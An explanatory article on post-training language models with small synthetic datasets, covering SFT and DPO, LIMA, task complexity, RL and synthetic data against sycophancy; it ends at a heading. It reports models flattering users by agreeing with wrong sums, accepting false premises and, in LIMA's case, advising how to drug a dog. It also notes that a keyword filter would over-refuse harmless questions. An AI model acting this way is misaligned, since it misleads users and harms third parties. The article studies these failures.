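# Aligning Pretrained Language Models with Small Synthetic Datasets

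## What it takes to change a pretrained model's behaviour

A large language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model. All later training that shapes the model's behaviour is called post-training. It affects whether the model answers a question, refuses a dangerous request, or agrees with a user who is wrong. Alignment is the part of post-training that aims to make a model more honest, safer or more obedient to a written policy. Much of the text used for alignment is now synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it or a program filled it in from templates. Some alignment datasets are very small. For example, the LIMA experiment used 1,000 hand-picked examples in 2023, and AI agents designed a dataset of 2,400 examples in 2026.

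A base model is trained only to continue text. An answer is one plausible continuation of a question, but so is a second question, or the rest of an exam paper. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 119 kinds of task, giving it only the instructions. They wrote that it "basically cannot follow human instructions at all". It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. It scored 6.8 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and 39.9 after further training on examples that GPT-3 itself had written. Part of that gain must come from learning when to stop, since a rambling answer overlaps poorly with a short reference. Still, GPT-3's own output can hardly have taught it many new facts, so most of the ability to do these tasks was probably already in the base model.

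In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the task as selecting the desired behaviour from what the model has already learned. A model should have learned about a misconception that half of people hold, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers.

### The usual stages

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and high-scoring responses become more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order after two extra rounds of pretraining-style training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models,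 also follows it. Its RL stage rewards the model only when a program can verify that the answer is correct, as with a sum.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used an older method to train Meta's Llama 2-Chat. They trained separate reward models on human judgements and used the scores for RL. Current recipes can be longer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages, most of them for reasoning, coding and tool use. Of the 939,344 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT mix, about 111,000 concern safety or requests the model should decline. It is therefore slightly unfair to compare the size of an alignment dataset with that of a full post-training pipeline.

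### Two loss functions

A loss is a number that training pushes down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the SFT loss for one example as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response to imitate, $n$ its length in tokens, $y_i$ its token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before that one. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token. The prompt's tokens provide context but don't count toward the loss. The fraction in front gives every example equal weight. Lambert and colleagues instead summed the loss over tokens, which gives longer responses more weight, and got better results in their early tests.

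SFT shows the model what to write and never what to avoid. Preference data do both. The older method first fits a reward model to the preferences and then runs RL against it, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible model under that penalty determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from how far training has moved the logarithm of a response's probability:

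$$s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as SFT left it. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

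Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

Suppose a toy model can give only two answers to a prompt, the preferred one with probability 20% and the rejected one with 80%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the model equals its reference, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. The gradient for each answer's raw score has size $\beta\times\sigma(0)=0.05$, and training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's. A step size of 10, far too large for a real model, changes the scores by +0.5 and −0.5. The preferred answer's probability rises to about 40%, the loss falls to 0.644, and the next gradient is slightly smaller, at 0.0475.

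After this step the loss has fallen because it measures movement away from the reference, even though the model still gives the rejected answer more often than not. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. A real model has many other possible responses, so the loss can fall while both of these become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The weighting that weakens the push also matters. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model's output could degenerate.

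DPO is sensitive to its settings. Lambert and colleagues took a model that averaged 55.7 on their tests and trained it on one public preference dataset, using a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. The resulting averages ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A disappointing result from a small dataset may therefore be due mostly to the training settings.

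### How models write training data

Self-Instruct, one of two papers from December 2022 that established the pattern, started with 175 tasks written by people. Researchers prompted GPT-3 with eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two it had generated, and it continued the list. It then generated inputs and answers for the new tasks. A program discarded near-copies of existing instructions, tasks that involved images, and identical inputs with conflicting answers. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, each with an example, and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Training on the data still worked, and Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format.

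*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, added a step in which the model critiques and rewrites its own responses. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The next prompt asks the model to identify what is harmful in the draft, and the model names the invasion of privacy. A further prompt asks for a rewrite, and the model then advises against the idea. The original request and the rewritten answer become an SFT example, without the critique. Bai and colleagues drew the critique instructions at random from 16 written principles and had the model revise its response to each of 182,831 prompts four times. For the RL stage, a model replaced human judges of harm by choosing which of two responses better fitted a principle. People still judged helpfulness.

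Most pipelines since then recombine these steps of prompting, drafting, critiquing, rewriting and filtering, which do not all matter equally. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that skipping them made little difference in large models. Filtering can use rules, as in Self-Instruct, or scores from a second model. Pipelines also need to add variety, because models otherwise repeat themselves. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues varied the prompts using about 250,000 invented personas, such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks".

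Another choice is who writes the responses. Data are self-generated if the responses come from the model that will be trained on them. Using responses from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. Distillation is now routine. For example, the SFT data in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Distillation can also improve performance. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the answers in their dataset, GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better.

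The drawback is distribution shift, the gap between the text a model would itself produce and the text it trains on. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a teacher's answer mixes its way of following instructions with knowledge that the student cannot absorb from such data. They made the teacher favour tokens to which it gave a much higher probability than its own base version did. Students trained on these answers scored higher on one chat benchmark than students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers, in all nine pairings of teacher and student. Lambert and colleagues also got better results from DPO when some of the responses came from the model they were about to train. The distinction between a model's own text and another model's can be unclear. In Constitutional AI, a model already trained to be helpful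 wrote the revisions, and a base model trained on them.

### Three meanings of "little data"

A dataset can be small in its number of examples, its number of tokens or the computing time needed to train on it. Claims about small datasets usually refer to the number of examples, and even that varies widely across published pipelines. The figures for Olmo 3's Instruct model come from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which reuses that model's data.

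| Pipeline | Source | SFT examples | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Bai and colleagues | about 1 million responses | 182,831 by a model, 135,296 by people |
| Llama 2-Chat | Touvron and colleagues | 27,540 | 1,418,091, all by people |
| Tülu 3 | Lambert and colleagues | 939,344 | 271,409 (8B model), 334,302 (70B model) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

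Llama 2-Chat has a small dataset in one column and a large one in the next. Its comparisons trained reward models, whereas Tülu 3's pairs trained the language model itself.

Examples differ greatly in length. A worked example in Self-Instruct averages fewer than 50 words, while the SFT set in *Rufus-Air* has 44.5 billion tokens across 9.01 million examples, or roughly 4,900 tokens each. A thousand Rufus-Air examples would contain more text than 50,000 from Self-Instruct. Measured in tokens, all post-training is small compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage and 45 billion for its post-training, which is less than 1% as many.

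Computing time depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of passes over it, and in RL the model must also generate text to be scored. The SFT and DPO stages for the 8B version of Tülu 3 took about 270 GPU-hours together. Pretraining the 7B version of Llama 2 took 184,320 GPU-hours, but on older chips, so the comparison is rough.

None of these measures includes the money or work that goes into making and choosing the data. Wang and colleagues spent about $600 generating their dataset and $338 training GPT-3 on it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT set of fewer than 100,000 examples drawn from a pool of more than ten million. For Tülu 3's preference data, each prompt needed four responses, and GPT-4o rated every response on four qualities. The team then trained many models to find the best mixture. A final dataset of 1,000 examples may have taken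 similar work to produce.

### Measuring what the model lost

Training a model for one kind of behaviour can damage something else, and a fall in its general ability is called capability loss. The standard check is to run the same benchmarks before and after training and compare the average scores. These averages can hide losses, because a model that newly fails 60 questions out of 1,000 and newly answers 60 others correctly gets the same score as before.

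Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count question by question. Forgetting is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before training and wrongly after it; the reverse is a gain. On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are luck, so they subtract the share that guessing would produce:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})$$

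where $k$ is the number of options and $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, guessing accounts for 2% of the questions. Across the model families in their study, teaching base models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, worst in questions about culture and general knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues add that a newly wrong answer need not mean that the knowledge has gone. The model may only have become less likely to bring it out.

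Papers on alignment training often report "no significant drop" on a handful of benchmarks. This is a weaker claim than "no loss", partly because short benchmarks measure changes imprecisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an invented comparison on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. One model scores 3.1 points below the other, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The difference is not significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of seven points. Even if the measured change were zero, the interval could be wide. If training turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the interval would extend almost five points to either side. With 5,000 questions, it would extend less than one point.

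These intervals leave out some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so each question needs several attempts. Training also adds randomness. Three SFT runs of the 70B Tülu 3 model that differed only in the random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. To support a claim of "no loss", researchers need to set the largest acceptable drop in advance and then show that the interval excludes any larger drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this sort, but they are far from standard.

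Better statistics do not help with abilities that no benchmark covers. Lambert and colleagues held back a group of tests during development to check whether their choices generalised, but none of those tests covered safety. The third RL version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat improved overall but got worse at composing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues discovered this by reading the model's responses, and fixed it by adding the best responses from earlier versions back into the training data.

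## One thousand examples, and whether post-training adds anything new

The best-known argument for small alignment datasets comes from an experiment that used almost no synthetic data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but responses in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers.

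Training used SFT, without preference data or RL. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out text but its answers got better, so Zhou and colleagues picked the final version by hand, using 50 further prompts.

Crowd workers then compared the model with its April 2023 competitors on 300 test prompts. They preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback, the figure was 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of 52,000 examples. The test was not entirely independent of the training data. The people who wrote the two sets of prompts had been in contact, and of the 50 test prompts that Zhou and colleagues examined, 43 resembled a training example in format.

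Smaller experiments with a 7B model supported the same conclusion. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not help. In live dialogues, the original model failed on 15 of 42 turns, while a version trained with 30 extra dialogues failed on 1 of 46.

The model did less well on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

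Zhou and colleagues took their results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can produce a good chat model. It is weaker evidence that the model learned only style, because the main test was whether people liked the answers.

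### Tests of reasoning and safety

People can like an answer for its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers highly because they were fluent, confident and well structured, but the answers were often false. On standard benchmarks, the models did no better than their base models.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found a similar gap with LIMA's own data. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better in 84.4% of cases and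 the GSM8K copy's better in 0.24%. On questions that require combining two facts, however, GPT-4o mostly favored the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of data, from 100 examples to 10,000 where a dataset had that many. Performance $P$ on mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-step questions rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

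If $b$ were 4, ten times the data would multiply the score by about 1.8. To find out what was improving, they had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is the best evidence that SFT can keep improving a model beyond a thousand examples. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, however, since the base model may already have been able to reason this way, but unreliably.

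Post-training can add factual knowledge, although small alignment datasets are rarely designed to do so. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its training cutoff, and it then answered 65% of direct questions about them correctly. A copy first trained on two-step questions about older material answered 81% correctly and was also better at combining the new facts with old ones (55% against 37%).

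Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* by retraining only the last step of a language model's computation. The model's layers turn its input into a vector $h$, and a final matrix $W$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token, $Wh$. They froze everything in the Llama 2 base models except $W$, and trained $W$ to match the token probabilities of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's aligned version. They call whatever the modified model gains superficial, because it can choose different words but still processes the context exactly as before.

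The table gives their results for the 7B model. It includes a version trained on the LIMA data and one that received only a fixed prompt. The prompting method comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which found that base and aligned models agree on the most likely token at most positions. AdvBench is a set of harmful questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

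| Version of Llama 2 7B | GSM8K problems solved | Harmful responses on AdvBench | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Fixed prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| LIMA data | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| New output matrix | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

The new matrix reproduced all of the safety gain but only about half of the gain in mathematics. In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The modified model set out the steps neatly, as Llama 2-Chat did, but added the prices up to $894 instead of $694.

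The LIMA data made the model less safe than the base model, probably because it had learned to answer questions, including harmful ones, and 13 refusals were too few to offset this. The new matrix's perfect score also calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues found that the base and aligned models differ most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, which is where a refusal usually begins. A change in word choice can be enough to refuse an openly harmful question, but it may not be enough for a request like the one about the dog, where the model has to work out that something is wrong.

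### Task complexity

In these studies, "superficial" can mean that training needs few examples, that it changes a small part of the model, or that a prompt would work as well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, puts all three on one scale, the length of a computer program in bits.

They define a task $T$ by a probability distribution over inputs and a function that scores each output. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the distribution. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

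$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of word problems would have to contain everything it needs to understand English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity allows the program to read the weights $\theta$ of a model for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

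$P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest message that would enable the computer of someone who already has the model to do the task well. The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cut-off for "simple", so they plot the best performance they can find at each length.

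They build the programs as Python scripts, and software libraries count as part of the machine. A script can adapt the model in three ways:

- It can contain a prompt, which the model itself helps to compress. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with probability one half costs 1 bit and a token with probability one in a thousand costs about 10. Text that the model finds predictable is nearly free.
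- It can contain training examples, compressed in the same way. The script unpacks a batch, trains the model on it and moves on to the next. The training takes computing time but adds nothing to the program's length.
- It can contain an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that modify the model's matrices. The simplest adapter for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 131,072 bits, or about 16 kilobytes.

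With an empty prompt, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the 32B version of Olmo 3 to 72.2%, a gain of at least 42 percentage points. Most of the shortest programs consist of a compressed prompt and a 3,704-bit script that runs it. If this program is one of them, its compressed prompt takes up only 654 bits.

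The same model needed a program 275 times as long, about 151 kilobytes, to gain another six points and reach 78.4%. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest. English-to-French translation showed a similar pattern, with a large early gain from a program of 3,992 bits. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", all the models needed programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

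These curves settle part of the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can reach good performance even if the best performance requires a long one, so their finding that more data keeps helping is compatible with the new version of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that training only the output matrix is a poor way to find a short program. In Olmo 3 7B, it gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to call only this kind of change superficial. That seems right about program length, but Chen and colleagues were asking which computations inside the model have to change, which program length doesn't measure.

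Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to plateau on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model. On this view, post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible.

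Post-training has moved the information into the weights, where the definition no longer includes it. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to describe as only making an existing ability easier to reach.

### How far to trust the program lengths

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, so every length in the study is an upper bound, set by the shortest program the researchers found. This makes the small numbers more reliable than the large ones. The 545-byte program exists, and a shorter one would only strengthen the case. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is almost certainly far too high. It is the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program apparently stores a complete retrained copy of the model. But the researchers trained that copy on a dataset that compresses to about 3.75 megabytes. A program containing the compressed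 data and the same training settings should be able to reproduce the copy at less than a thousandth of the length. The drop from gigabytes to about a kilobyte therefore partly reflects how the researchers searched for programs. The figures for Olmo 3, a drop of about 500-fold on GSM8K and 2,500-fold on IFEval, are probably a better guide to the true reduction.

The lengths also leave out the search for the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote one of their prompts by hand and tried many dataset sizes, adapters and learning rates, but they measure only the finished program. A short program can still take a lot of work to find. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues name the effort of writing examples like LIMA's as the main limitation of their approach.

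The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect they found when comparing models before and after post-training. They repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference, and kept their general conclusion. The pretrained models also appear to come from the end of the first training stage, as in the rest of the study. If so, the comparison also includes the effect of a middle stage, which for SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training itself. That middle stage may account for much of the difference.

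### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training now does much more than change a model's style, such as producing the long chains of reasoning that current models write before answering. One can accept this and still think that post-training mostly elicits abilities from pretraining. RL is the hardest case for that view, because the model learns from its own attempts and could in principle discover something new.

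Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If RL improves the first attempt but the base model catches up when both get many attempts, RL has mainly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after it. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since the answers are single numbers. The same paper found that longer training added a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

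*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a simple reason why ordinary RL would stay within the base model's reach. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the choice and order of training problems, can overcome this.

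Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's token choices account for the gain from RL. RL had raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. They let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The small share of changed tokens does not necessarily mean that RL taught the model little, because 4% of a response that averages 6,217 tokens is still about 250 tokens, and the RL model had to supply all of them.

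RL can also work through a tiny change to the weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They argue that SFT pushes the model to absorb every detail of an example, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem, while the RL signal is only whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the total is at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

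The model had already been post-trained, though, so this result is what we would expect if post-training makes good performance easy to reach. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In a different evaluation in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. Scores improved more on harder problems, rising from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024, for instance.

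*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) most clearly separates learning the form of an answer from learning to solve the problem. The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter base model a short round of SFT on eight three-line examples with deliberately wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then trained it with RL on GSM8K. This model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when SFT used the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% without any SFT. The eight examples could only have taught the model how to lay out an answer, so the rest of the improvement came from RL.

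Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, but this doesn't show that wrong examples are better than right ones. Such a large difference in that direction looks more like noise between training runs. The study also covers only one small model and one dataset. Still, it supports the part of the LIMA argument that matters most for small datasets, which is that a handful of examples can establish a format.

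### Skills and values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns skills such as mathematics and translation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that a model is "adapted" to a task, rather than "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their definition could in principle cover honesty or harmlessness, but someone would have to specify the distribution of situations and the scoring function. That is easy for word problems but harder for honesty, because the situations that matter most may be rare or missing from the test, and there is often no simple way to score a response.

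This matters because a short program can score well on a test for the wrong reason. A rule that refuses every prompt containing certain dangerous words would take very few bits and might do well on AdvBench, but it would also refuse harmless questions and miss the request about the dog. A small alignment dataset could teach a model something similar, so it is important to test the model on situations unlike the training data.

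There is still good reason to expect small datasets to work for values. Pretraining data includes a great deal about honest and considerate behaviour, so a short message may be enough to elicit that behaviour from the model. But the data also includes deception and cruelty, and an equally short message may elicit those too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier a harmful task becomes once a model's weights are public. Safety training is easy to damage, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as ten examples were enough to do so.

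## Sycophancy: synthetic examples compared with a larger model

A developer who wants a more honest model could train a larger one instead of building a dataset. Larger models know more and make fewer mistakes, so they might also behave better. Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, is a good test of this idea because researchers have measured it at many model sizes and have also tried to remove it with synthetic data.

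### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The best-known early comparison concerned following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on example responses and rankings of model outputs from about 40 contractors. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the RL stage 31,000. The contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same GPT-3 85% of the time.

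Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than investing in larger models.

People wrote and ranked this data, so the study provides no direct evidence about synthetic examples. It also mostly tested whether a model did what users asked, which base models do badly at any size. On TruthfulQA, the small model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories before adding that there was no hard evidence for them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted false premises because the training set had too few prompts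 containing them.

The RL stage made the models worse at reading comprehension, at choosing sensible endings for short passages, and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed pretraining text into the RL stage, which then maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

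The first part is the reward $r$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The second part is higher when the model still predicts pretraining text $z$ well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the performance drops on every test. The model overtook GPT-3 at choosing endings but stayed behind on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the penalty $\beta$ instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

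### Sycophancy grew with size in PaLM

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured sycophancy in Google's PaLM models, which range from 8 to 540 billion parameters, and in their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. In the main test, a user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks for the model's view. The questions have no correct answer, so the test measures how often the model's choice matches the user's.

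Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate of answers matching the user's biography by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion raised the rate by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the 8B model. Without the biographies, the models had no particular preference for those answers.

Some of the increase in sycophancy with model size may just reflect skill. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion, which a model must be able to do to flatter the user.

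Another test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums when the user had expressed no opinion. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, even models that had rejected the sums tended to agree, including the largest.

### Turning labelled data into examples

Wei and colleagues then built training examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth. They used 17 public datasets of labelled short texts, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review or detecting irony. A program turned each labelled text into a true or false claim, generated a user with a randomly chosen opinion, and added a question asking whether the model agreed with the claim.

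In one example, the labelled text is "this movie is great" and the label is "positive sentiment". The invented user is Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford with a doctorate in linguistics from MIT, who disagrees that the text is positive. The model has to answer "Agree", because the claim is true. The same text can produce four kinds of example:

| Claim about "this movie is great" | User's opinion | Answer to learn |
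|---|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| It is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| It is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| It is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

The user is right in half of these cases, so a model that always agrees with the user, or always disagrees, gets half of them wrong. The program also varied the user's name, age and universities, and the order of the two options.

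This only works if the model can judge the claim. If it can't, neither the user's opinion nor anything else helps it find the answer, so the example teaches it to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 examples at random, removed the user's opinion from each, and asked every model whether the claim was true. For each model, they deleted the examples it got wrong, so each had its own training set. The 62B model was almost always right on the sums with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

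The dataset is about a hundred times the size of LIMA's, but training was short. The researchers mixed in one part of ordinary instruction data for every five parts of synthetic data and trained for 1,000 steps. This took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8B model and six hours on 512 chips for the 540B model. Most of the improvement on the sums came in the first 500 steps. After 1,000 steps, sycophancy on the opinion questions slowly began to rise again.

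### Results by model size

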